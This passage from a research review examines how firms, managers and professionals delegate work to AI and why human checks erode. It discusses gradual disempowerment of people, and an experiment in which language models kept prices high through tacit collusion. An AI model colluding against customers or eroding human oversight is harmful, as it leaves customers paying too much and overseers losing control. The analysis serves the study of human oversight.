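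Liability works more directly, because it makes the firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. In the complaint example, a shop that had to compensate customers in full for errors would keep its checks. But liability does less to preserve checks as AI improves. If the AI errs 1% of the time and a check still catches 80% of its errors, 100 checks prevent fewer than one error, and checking is worthwhile only if an error is at least as bad for the shop as losing 1,000 minutes of work.

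At that point the checks would cost more than the errors they prevent. But this calculation leaves out people's gradual loss of influence over what the economy does, which worries Kulveit and colleagues. No single refund causes that loss, so no customer could sue over it.

A rule that requires every competitor to keep a human check removes the advantage of dropping it. In the twelve-country experiment, firms' investment plans responded to domestic rivals but not to foreign ones. This gives some reason to doubt the usual objection that firms in a country with such a rule will lose to firms abroad. Foreign rivals may matter much more to firms that sell worldwide, including AI companies.

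In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios like gradual disempowerment, in which each change reinforces the next, leave out the people who would resist by striking, organising or voting for restrictions. Jedlička points to American screenwriters, whose union demanded limits on AI in 2023, and expects skilled workers to be better placed to organise than the workers displaced by earlier machines. The same technology could also lead to different results in different countries, because the EU has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China has binding rules of its own.

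This makes a smooth, worldwide loss of control less likely, but resistance might still fail. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but their direct impact was short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a powerful group to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms would use their wealth to weaken public resistance.

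Owners and managers have reason to resist handing decisions to AI, because they would lose power too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the pressure to compete must be weighed against people's interest in not losing control completely. This is a good objection to the idea that business leaders would knowingly give up all their power, but it is weaker if they do so without noticing. An executive who approves every AI proposal still has the title, the salary and the right to say no, and may feel more powerful as the firm grows.

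*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) concludes that the outcome is a design choice, since people can still build institutions to shape how AI agents behave. This answers the claim that the outcome is inevitable, but it doesn't help a single firm whose rivals have already dropped their checks, because only governments or firms acting together can make that choice.

### When rivals let software set prices

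Pricing is a useful test of the undercutting argument because firms can delegate it completely and rivals can respond within minutes. Prices may stay high when every seller uses software to set them, whereas they should fall if delegation always makes competition fiercer.

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp. Each earns €100 a day if both charge a high price and €60 if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns €180 a day until its rival responds. If the rival's manager takes a week to notice, the undercutter gains €560, and it takes two weeks of low prices to wipe out that gain. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the undercutter gains about €3 and loses it within two hours. Neither shop then has much reason to cut its price, so prices can stay high without any agreement between them, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

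*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models kept prices above the competitive level in a simulated market where each firm sets its own price. In the simplest such market, where products are identical, firms should undercut one another until price falls to cost. The experiment shows that AI systems can avoid this undercutting without an explicit agreement. But simulated markets leave out much of what limits prices in real ones, such as new sellers and customers who decide to wait, and they don't show whether firms adopt pricing software because their rivals have.

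If real markets behave this way, a firm that keeps human pricing need not fear that its rivals' software will undercut it. But firms that have delegated pricing would have little reason to take it back, because they benefit from high prices. A manager could review every price in time to change it and find nothing wrong, since each one is a sensible response to what a rival charges. Customers would pay too much and have no say in the price.

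## How founders and managers decide what to hand over

A shop that feels pressure from its rivals to use a chatbot still has to decide which complaints the chatbot will handle. A manager or founder usually makes that decision, rather than the service agents who answer complaints. The AI saves an agent 18 minutes on each complaint, but the manager or founder neither gains that time nor has to face the customers who get a wrong answer. The manager's choice therefore depends on what she believes about the AI, how she likes to run a team, and what her own bosses reward.

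### Founders who agree about the AI but not about using it

In the Harvard Business School working paper *Delegating to AI*, Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) separated what founders believe about AI from what they want it to do. They surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups, which averaged 16 employees. Two-thirds of the startups offered a product or service that included generative AI, so most of the founders probably knew the technology well.

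Each founder estimated how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person. They then rated, separately, how likely they would be to give the work to a person, an AI, or both together.

| Who would do the work | Average likelihood |
|---|---|
| A person working with AI | 74.2% |
| A person alone | 42.2% |
| AI alone | 39.3% |

The researchers also randomly showed each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service. Founders who saw the optimistic version rated the AI's ability about 5 percentage points higher than those who saw the pessimistic one, and were about 4 points more willing to let it work alone. If the information affected willingness only by changing founders' beliefs about the AI's ability, each extra point in their rating added about 0.8 points of willingness.

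Beliefs therefore matter, but they explained only a minority of the differences between founders. Even founders who agreed that AI could match a skilled person on about half of inquiries differed sharply in whether they would let it work alone. The experiment seems to have been designed partly to separate beliefs from preferences, since an AEA RCT Registry (2025) entry for what appears to be the same experiment lists founders' preferences, after controlling for changes in beliefs, as a separate outcome.

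Some of the unexplained variation is probably taste, but some may reflect how much founders have to lose. Even if two founders have the same tastes and beliefs, a wrong answer to a customer might ruin one who depends on ten large clients but only be a nuisance to one who sells a €5 app. Survey ratings are also noisy, which adds to the unexplained variation.

The founders disagreed just as much about what AI had done for their firms. On average, those using it thought they would need 55% more employees without it, but the median was 17%, and about 30% said they would need nobody extra. Founders who had formally built AI into their firm's workflows estimated 91% more on average, compared with 24% where staff used it informally. These are guesses about a hypothetical situation, and founders who have reorganised their companies around AI have some reason to want to believe the effort was worthwhile.

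### Store managers who drift apart

Unlike a one-time survey of founders, *Find the Good. Seek the Unity* (Liu, Yue, Leung and Zhang, 2025) followed 875 store managers over time. The managers could delegate routine decisions to an AI system, and the study found that their willingness to delegate may polarise. Those who recognised the AI's ability delegated more over time, while others reduced its role. According to a project description from City University of Hong Kong, the records run from January 2017 to September 2019 and the AI was introduced in March 2018, so it was an older kind of AI than today's chatbots.

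The records show what a manager delegated each day, but not how willing she was to delegate. To estimate her willingness, the researchers used a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical method that uses observed behaviour to infer a changing state that can't be observed directly. In the basic version, the chance of being in a given state tomorrow depends only on today's state.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager is either willing or reluctant. A willing manager delegates on 90% of days and a reluctant one on 20%. If both states seem equally likely at first and she delegates today, the probability that she is willing becomes

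(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

If she keeps the decision instead, it falls to about 11%. With data from many managers over many days, the method can also estimate how often people switch between the states and what makes them switch.

Early experience matters if it changes the odds of switching. For example, if a manager has a 10% chance each week of turning from reluctant to willing while the AI is doing well in her store, and a 2% chance of turning back, she will be willing about 83% of the time in the long run. If the AI does badly and the two chances are reversed, the figure is about 17%.

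The gap can last only if early results affect later ones. Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which managers' appraisals of the AI affect their willingness to delegate, which in turn affects their appraisals. In the project description, they propose that managers judge the AI by whether it decides as they would and whether sales improve, and that managers lean towards the opinion they already hold. A reluctant manager can still see how often the AI agrees with her, but she may learn much less about whether its decisions would have sold more, because she seldom lets it decide.

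Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better. Delegating may have helped them, but the pattern could also have arisen simply because managers whose stores suited the AI saw good results early and then delegated more.

Managers may also hold back for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about the AI. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, an older study of a supermarket chain, found that managers consistently changed the orders an automated system recommended. It considers the possibility that managers' incentives differed from the system's goal of minimising costs. For example, a manager whose boss complains about empty shelves but never about spoiled food has good reason to order more than the system recommends, however accurate its forecasts are.

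Store software also does nearly the same job every day, so last month's results are a fair guide to next month's. A general chatbot can write good letters but bad sales forecasts. A manager who judges it by the first task she tries may give it too much of her other work, or none.

### News that makes managers pull back

Managers below the top can slow down AI even when senior executives want it. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Pakistani football factories, where workers resisted a cost-saving technology by misinforming the owners about it. The workers had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over a decision.

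Merritt and colleagues tested what changes managers' minds by randomly assigning 1,995 supervisors in the United States and Britain to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One covered research on AI and productivity, another research on how AI may displace workers, and a neutral one described the main AI companies.

The video on job losses lowered managers' plans to adopt AI and their willingness to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average on these measures. The video also lowered the staff numbers they planned for by 0.2 standard deviations. The productivity video had no significant average effect, but it made managers whose teams rarely used AI about 0.2 standard deviations more willing to argue for it.

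After seeing the news about job losses, managers planned for less AI and fewer staff. If they had seen AI mainly as a cheap replacement for staff, they should have planned for more AI. Merritt and colleagues interpret the result as caution, a wish to keep things as they are, and the fall in AI plans was larger among managers who had expected to take on more staff. The managers' beliefs are consistent with caution about adopting AI, as the video made AI seem riskier and less useful, and each change accounted for about half of the effect on adoption plans. Neither change explains the fall in staffing plans. Perhaps the video made some managers worry about the economy.

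The result also affects how to interpret Colaiacovo and Koning's experiment with founders. They compared good news with bad news, so we can't tell which message caused the 5-point gap. Most of Merritt and colleagues' managers already thought well of AI, so good news could do little to improve their opinion, and the same may have been true of the founders.

The managers answered minutes after watching a video, so their plans may have changed within the week. They came from an online panel whose members are probably more used to digital tools than most managers. The questions were also about using AI in general, not about letting it make decisions.

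### Clear guidance and trust

Managers influence AI use even when they make no formal decision about it. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week than otherwise similar employees who did not think so.

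Employees who reported good feedback were more likely to perceive a clear strategy, as were those who trusted their leaders, though to a lesser extent. Makridis suggests that people infer the strategy from how their managers behave day to day rather than from a policy document. The link between AI use and perceiving a clear strategy could also run the other way, because someone who uses AI every day has more reason to find out what the strategy is.

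The same surveys cover engagement and burnout. In standard deviations, frequent AI use had these associations:

| | Without a clear strategy | With a clear strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement at work | −0.014 | +0.199 |
| Burnout | +0.115 | +0.041 |

Makridis says a clear strategy tends to reverse both relationships, but in these figures the relationship with burnout only weakens. When Makridis followed the same people over time, the extra engagement that came with a clear strategy shrank from 0.213 to 0.064, which suggests that much of it reflects lasting differences between people or employers.

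In the model behind the study, a worker chooses a, the share of her tasks that she does with AI's help, to maximise

aB(E, S) − c(a; θ).

In this model, the benefit of using AI on a task, B, rises with the employer's investment in things like training and with the clarity of the manager's guidance. The downside of experimenting shrinks as people feel safer making mistakes, which θ measures. If a is the share of tasks done with AI and the downside is a²/(2θ), for example, the best choice is a = θB. Better guidance that raises B from 0.4 to 0.8 then raises AI use from 20% to 40% of tasks where θ is 0.5, and from 40% to 80% where θ is 1.

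The model leaves out checking, where the same feeling of safety could do harm. If a manager promises that nobody will suffer for early mistakes with AI, a worker loses less from an error and so, by the checking rule, has less reason to look for errors. The Gallup data record how often people use AI, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Conversations that leaders keep for themselves

Managers seem particularly unwilling to hand over their own conversations with staff to AI. *Delegating (or not) to machines*, by Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, reports four studies with 2,507 participants in total. The studies covered only AI assistants that talk to employees on a leader's behalf, not software that helps leaders word their own messages.

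In one study, 206 American managers imagined that their company had offered them an AI assistant that would regularly ask their staff for feedback. They were less willing to use it than to ask for the feedback themselves. Across the studies, the main reason was that leaders thought they should show employees that they care, and that an AI assistant would make this harder. Wanting to stay in control of the conversation also mattered, but less consistently.

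The researchers compared an AI assistant with a human one and found that the reluctance was specific to the AI, not just a dislike of delegating. It was strongest for sensitive matters and weaker for routine operational ones.

Better software might not change this. Greater accuracy would ease a manager's fear that an AI will give her staff wrong information, but not her worry that they will feel slighted because she didn't come herself. However, the managers were mostly saying what they intended to do with tools they didn't have, and someone with forty feedback conversations to fit into a week may care less about appearances than she expected.

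### An AI agent with a job title

Some companies give an AI agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its charts.

The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the supposed author differed. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that the documents came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and others that they came from Alex, a human employee.

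Among the 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no significant average effect on any main outcome. Among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts, calling the AI an employee made a difference:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Error-finding score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility given to themselves | 51% | 42% |
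| Share of responsibility given to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The score, known as F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a manager's flags that were right and R is the share of errors she caught. A manager who flags eight passages and catches four of a document's ten errors scores 0.44. The human label caused no similar drop, so the word "employee" can't explain the result by itself.

Emma Wiles, who led the study, compares the effect to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then blaming Steve for its mistakes. These managers were "just sort of like, it's already not my job", Wiles told HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Matthew Kropp, another of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that an AI can't be accountable because nobody can fire it or review its performance.

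If a manager's own loss from an error shrinks in proportion to her sense of responsibility, she should spend less time checking. In Lijo's model, with the earlier numbers, a fall in responsibility from 51% to 42% would raise the final error rate from 0.85% to just over 1%.

The extra requests for review may have been partly sensible. In the experiment, managers who requested a review were rewarded if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised if they had caught more, so those who checked badly were right to request one. In a company, though, the second reviewer might also assume that the errors were someone else's job.

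The finding comes from a small group. If 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations with AI agents on the chart, each label was tested on only about 60 of them. The March 2026 draft and HCAMag's account of the July version both put the drop at 16%, and only for this smaller group. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by some of the researchers, gives 18% and leaves out that most managers showed no clear effect. The label also did not increase adoption, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, so the experiment doesn't support companies' hopes that it will make staff more willing to use AI.

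### When the employer requires AI

An employer can also order staff to use AI. Gong, Li and Pu (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*, document such a case at a leading Chinese maker of cardiovascular devices, which they call MedTech Corp. An error there could reach a patient, so an employee who skips a check may be risking other people's welfare far more than her own.

One company's experience can't show whether requiring staff to use AI makes them check its work less carefully, because staff gain experience and the software improves over the same months. A better test would be to introduce the requirement in randomly chosen departments first, plant errors in the AI's work in all departments, and compare how many each group misses.

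The checking rule gives a rough idea of what happens when managers require or reward AI use. Suppose a service agent catches only 10% of the AI's errors, and an error is as bad for her as losing 400 minutes. With the other numbers as before, a complaint takes an average of 40 minutes by hand, including the losses from errors, 42 if she delegates it unchecked, and 46 if she delegates and checks. If the choice is hers, she works by hand. If her manager insists that every complaint goes through the AI, she delegates without checking, and the share of wrong answers doubles from 5% to 10%. A bonus for using AI has the same effect if it is worth more to her than 2 minutes per complaint.

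The mandate has no effect on people who already delegate to AI and check its work, because it changes neither the time a check takes nor the errors a check prevents. So the harm should come from people who had avoided AI because they were bad at checking it, and a manager who watches only the enthusiasts would miss that harm.

One software firm demanded that its developers double their output with AI. An order like this makes each minute more valuable, which can lead even people who are good at checking AI's work to stop checking it.

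What the employer measures also matters. Huang and colleagues assume that institutions judge workers by outcomes, but a manager who rewards AI use may count logins or prompts instead. A worker can meet that target by sending every AI draft unread, or by asking for a draft, deleting it and writing the reply herself. In the second case, the company records a success even though she has delegated nothing.

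## Why professionals hold back

Whether a service agent's resistance to AI drafts helps depends largely on why she resists. An agent who deletes the drafts and writes her own replies may be throwing away good help, or she may be the only person at the company who still reads the complaints. Her resistance protects human control if she rejects wrong drafts more often than right ones. If she rejects both at the same rate, customers wait longer and she catches few extra errors.

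### Looking as if you need the AI

People may use AI less when someone who can affect their career is watching. To test this for *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, they chose a category, saw an AI's answer, and could then switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. An HR specialist would score their work, and 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay.

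A random third of the workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Over 50 images, visibility led to about two fewer switches per worker and slightly more than one extra mistake. Workers did not become better at choosing which advice to refuse, so in this experiment the concern about appearances only kept them from useful help. When Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the first group's switches at random, that group's average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the other group's 20.3.

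In Almog's model, a worker whose switching is hidden should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below κ, the AI's chance of being right. If evaluators mark her down for switching, the threshold falls to κ − λ, where λ is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. When workers later scored other workers' records, they added 1 point for each extra percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching, so λ is about 0.36. With κ at 85%, a worker who expects that penalty keeps any answer she is more than 49% sure of. If she is 60% sure, she keeps her answer to look independent, even though switching would raise her chance of being right by 25 percentage points.

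The concern was hard to remove. Everyone knew the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate a worker would be on the same AI-assisted task. Half of the workers whose switching was visible also learned that the specialist had been assured of their strong record on the platform. This half switched just as rarely as the other half. Workers often explained that the reassurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

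They were also right to expect people like themselves to penalize AI use. Of the 93 returning workers who scored others' records, 69 clearly marked down AI use and only one clearly rewarded it, although their bonus depended only on accuracy. Some of this penalty may be reasonable, because if two workers have the same final score, the one who switched less probably got more right on her own. But the AI would be available in the next job too, and no worker on their own was more accurate than the AI.

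*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who work in medicine, law, journalism or public services, or study those who do. One interviewee from law said it had become "a little shameful to even just use ChatGPT for legal work". Shame may lead some lawyers to check their citations, but others may hide their use of AI, so their colleagues won't know to check the citations.

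Concern for reputation also makes it harder to monitor whether staff check the AI's advice. If a firm records how often staff override the AI, and they think a high rate makes them look careful, some will override good advice for show.

### Two opinions from one X-ray

Professionals may also hold back because they trust their own judgement, and they sometimes have information the AI lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists, using chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

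The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not become more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI never used, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. They were therefore right to think they had something to add, but they combined it badly with the AI's estimates.

The researchers describe how radiologists combine the two sources with the equation

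log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that she does not. The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply those odds. In the best-fitting model, d was 0.88, close to the correct value of 1, but b was only 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

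Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The AI rates it "possible" in 100 patients, 20 of whom have it, so a "possible" raises the probability from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. A radiologist notices a shadow in 100 of the 1,000 patients, half of whom have the condition. The AI has analysed the same shadow and rates most of these patients "probable". It rates only 40 of them "possible", and 10 of those 40 have the condition. For a patient with the shadow, a "possible" therefore lowers the probability from 50% to 25%.

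| How the radiologist uses the "possible" | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% |
| Allows for the shared X-ray | 25% |
| Treats it as independent, at full weight | 69% |
| Treats it as independent, at a weight of 0.26 | 55% |

Giving the AI too little weight limits the damage in this case, but it does harm when the AI has strong evidence of its own. If that evidence should lower her estimate from 50% to 10%, a weight of 0.26 lowers it only to 36%.

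The researchers estimate that treating their own judgment and the AI's prediction as independent would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. When radiologists saw the AI's prediction, their errors increased in those readings and fell in the quarter of readings where the AI should help them despite this mistake. Over all readings, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

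AI help improved radiologists' readings when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and made them worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, the AI should decide some cases alone and radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its estimate. For one common finding, a person should be involved in about half of the cases if missing it is harmful enough.

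Trusting one's own judgement therefore protects patients when the AI is unsure but delays useful help when it is sure. The AI in the experiment, first described in 2019, used only the X-ray. A newer system that also used the patient's history would leave the radiologist with less to add, but its evidence would overlap more with hers, which could make the double counting worse. Following the AI more often would not be enough to solve the problem. The hospital radiologists who came to reject fewer AI flags might still have been counting the same evidence twice.

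### Overruling a hiring test or a bail recommendation

Hiring managers and judges override algorithms in decisions about people. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could override its recommendations, but the more often a manager did so, the sooner that manager's hires tended to leave. If managers had mostly been acting on useful information from interviews, their overrides should have improved the results. Some may have been willing to accept a shorter stay from a better worker, but the researchers conclude that bias and mistakes explain many of the overrides.

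*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. It found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

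Most of these overrides gave people the final say without improving the decision. But a ban on overrides would also stop the judges who catch the algorithm's mistakes. A court can't identify those judges by counting overrides. It would have to follow what happened after each one, which is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Judges also have reasons besides accuracy to resist an algorithm. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but can't cross-examine a risk score. A judge who gives little weight to such a score may be protecting the defendant's right to challenge the evidence, although a judge's private hunch is no easier to challenge.

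### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame, often given as a reason professionals avoid AI, can also lead them to follow it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as potential jurors. Each read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient toward a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment.

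A physician who fears a lawsuit has reason to follow an AI's standard advice even when she thinks this patient needs something else. Fear of blame would then discourage the overrides that human control depends on.

Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results on blame and responsibility. In *Trusting machines with morality* (2026), Hüholt and Szech review evidence that people blame an AI less than a person for the same wrong, and punish someone less for a bad result if she delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. Another experiment found no clear difference in how responsible people felt when they shared a decision with a machine or with another person.

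The radiology experiment offers only indirect evidence about liability, because the radiologists were reading old cases and no patient could have sued them. A radiologist who feared a lawsuit over a missed disease might let an AI raise her estimate of the chance of disease but never lower it. Agarwal and colleagues reject fear of lawsuits as an explanation, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

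Uncertainty about blame may deter professionals as much as the amount of blame they expect on average. One public-sector interviewee told Yu and Talwalkar that a human mistake is easier to explain than an algorithm's, because one can say, for example, that someone failed to check properly. A professional who can't predict how a court or an employer will treat an AI error may avoid the tool altogether. Avoiding it protects control only if she does better work by hand than she would by using the AI and checking its output.

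### Handing over a moral choice

When a choice is morally uncomfortable, people may delegate it to escape responsibility. Earlier studies found that most people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech instead gave people a moral decision to make and let them delegate it.

Participants chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one in ten of the donations. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn which donation was made.

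In the first study, with 800 participants, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. A second study, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, compared real donations with hypothetical ones.

| Share who delegated | Hypothetical donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| To an AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| To another person | 20.7% | 15.9% |

The gap between the AI and the person therefore grew from about 5 to 14 percentage points when the donation was real. People who could delegate to an AI also rated it better at making such decisions when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63). The AI was the same in both cases, so Hüholt and Szech suggest that people adjusted their beliefs to justify giving up the decision.

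The change in beliefs was small, and some participants may have thought harder about the AI when real money was involved. In the first study, participants explained in their own words why they had delegated. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would make a better decision and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility. People may not recognise or admit a wish to avoid responsibility, but the answers could also be sincere.

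In the experiments, the alternative to the AI was a stranger with no special knowledge. A doctor can ask a colleague about a hard decision, so she might find the AI less attractive than these participants did. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that moral discomfort will keep people from handing over decisions. Most participants decided for themselves, but having an AI available made more of them give up the decision.

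### Training a replacement

Workers may also hold back because an AI that learns from them could replace them. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed each of 1,039 full-time American workers one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. Only one explained that firms can train AI on records of how their employees work, such as customer calls and screen recordings.

Workers who saw that version scored 35% higher on a measure of unwillingness to share their knowledge, for example by documenting their work in detail or recording a demonstration. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

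The effect was much smaller when participants made a real choice. The participants earned money by answering surveys, and the researchers asked to use their answers to train an AI that would do the same. Those who had seen the video about training were only about 3% less likely to agree, and the evidence for even that was weak. Workers might protect years of job experience more carefully than one set of survey answers, which is worth far less. But the 35% figure is based on what they said they would do, not on a real choice.

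Professionals have knowledge to withhold. About 60% said their personal AI chats contained information relevant to their work. Workers may also give knowledge away without realising it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute points out that AI meeting note-takers also record how skilled people handle difficult clients, and that these records can be used to train AI.

The researchers use a model to explain how withholding knowledge can leave everyone worse off. In a simplified version, a worker produces 100 a year. Each year, she and the firm split equally whatever she adds to what the firm could produce without her. If she shares everything she knows in the first year, the firm can train an AI that produces 60 without her, and her pay falls from 50 in the first year to 20 in the second. If she hides half of her knowledge, she produces only 50 in the first year, but the AI can then produce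 only 30.

| Totals over two years | Worker | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| AI, everything shared | 70 | 130 |
| AI, half hidden | 60 | 90 |

She would do better sharing everything than hiding half. But the firm can't see how much she knows, so her first-year pay can't depend on how much she shares. Once that pay is settled, hiding half raises her second-year pay by 15. The firm expects this and pays her less from the start.

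Of the workers who saw the video about training, 70% wanted the right to sell their own work data. Cullen and colleagues warn that this could backfire. If two service agents know much the same things, the firm can train its AI on either one's records, so neither can charge much. Each sale also weakens the other agent's bargaining position. If workers instead own the data together and bargain as a group, both workers and firms end up better off in their model than without AI.

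Unions have begun to bargain over such data. In 2023, the Screen Actors Guild won contract terms that stop American studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. These terms limit automation only as long as actors refuse consent. In the model, workers who own their data collectively share everything they know, which protects their income while automation goes ahead. A contract that required a person to check certain decisions would protect human control more directly.

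By withholding knowledge, professionals can protect the jobs of people who still know how to do the work and could notice the AI's mistakes. But they also leave gaps in the AI's training and in the notes that colleagues would need to check its work.

### Travel plans and emotional support

Some people hold back because they want to do the work themselves. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees uses AI for brainstorming but believes "in authoring everything I write myself". These preferences depend heavily on the task.

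For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one in each area, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none | Wanted AI to do all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
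| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Tasks at work averaged 1.96. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate. People who feared automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to delegate somewhat less. Privacy worries varied a lot between areas but did not predict the answers once the researchers accounted for other factors.

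A professional who values doing a task for its own sake has a good reason not to delegate it, even if an AI would do it better. Keeping the task also protects human control, as long as she still does it well, but her wish to keep it is little evidence of whether she would check an AI's work on the tasks she gives up.

When participants described how the AI should work, they asked for help or collaboration in about two-thirds of their answers and asked it to do the task itself in nearly half. Many wanted both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the AI to act while they keep some control. But participants explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did in only about 9% of answers. Others may have assumed they could, though people who don't think to ask for a review may also not do one.

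The participants were mostly familiar with AI, and they only imagined the tasks. Wheeler and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

Surveys like these may overstate people's reluctance to delegate difficult decisions. In Hüholt and Szech's second donation study, 17% of those who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult.

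## Software engineers and AI companies

Delegation to AI has gone furthest in software. Many programmers now describe the change they want and leave an AI agent to write the code, run it and fix whatever fails. Programmers are also skilled and have heavy workloads, and many work for firms that face fierce competition. If weak performers delegate first, slower programmers should have delegated before faster ones.

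### Who took up the tools

The early coding tools spread slowly. Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, found that only about half of engineers had started using AI 18 months after their firm adopted it. They dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for the coding assistants GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Firms bought licences at different times, so the researchers could compare firms that had bought one with firms that had not yet.

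Imas reports that after a firm bought licences for AI tools, its engineers' coding activity rose by 8.5% and they finished tasks 8.7% faster, with no measurable fall in quality. These averages include engineers who didn't use the tools. If those engineers gained nothing, the effect on users was probably about twice as large. Senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more than junior ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

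The one-half figure is now out of date. Jellyfish's *From Hype to Impact* reports that adoption was above 90% at most companies by October 2025, based on the share of coding time spent using AI. Jellyfish, whose records Chen and Stratton used, sells software for tracking engineers' work, so its customers may not be typical.

### Approving less, interrupting more

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has measured how much freedom people give its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time of the study, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user turned the requests off. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%.

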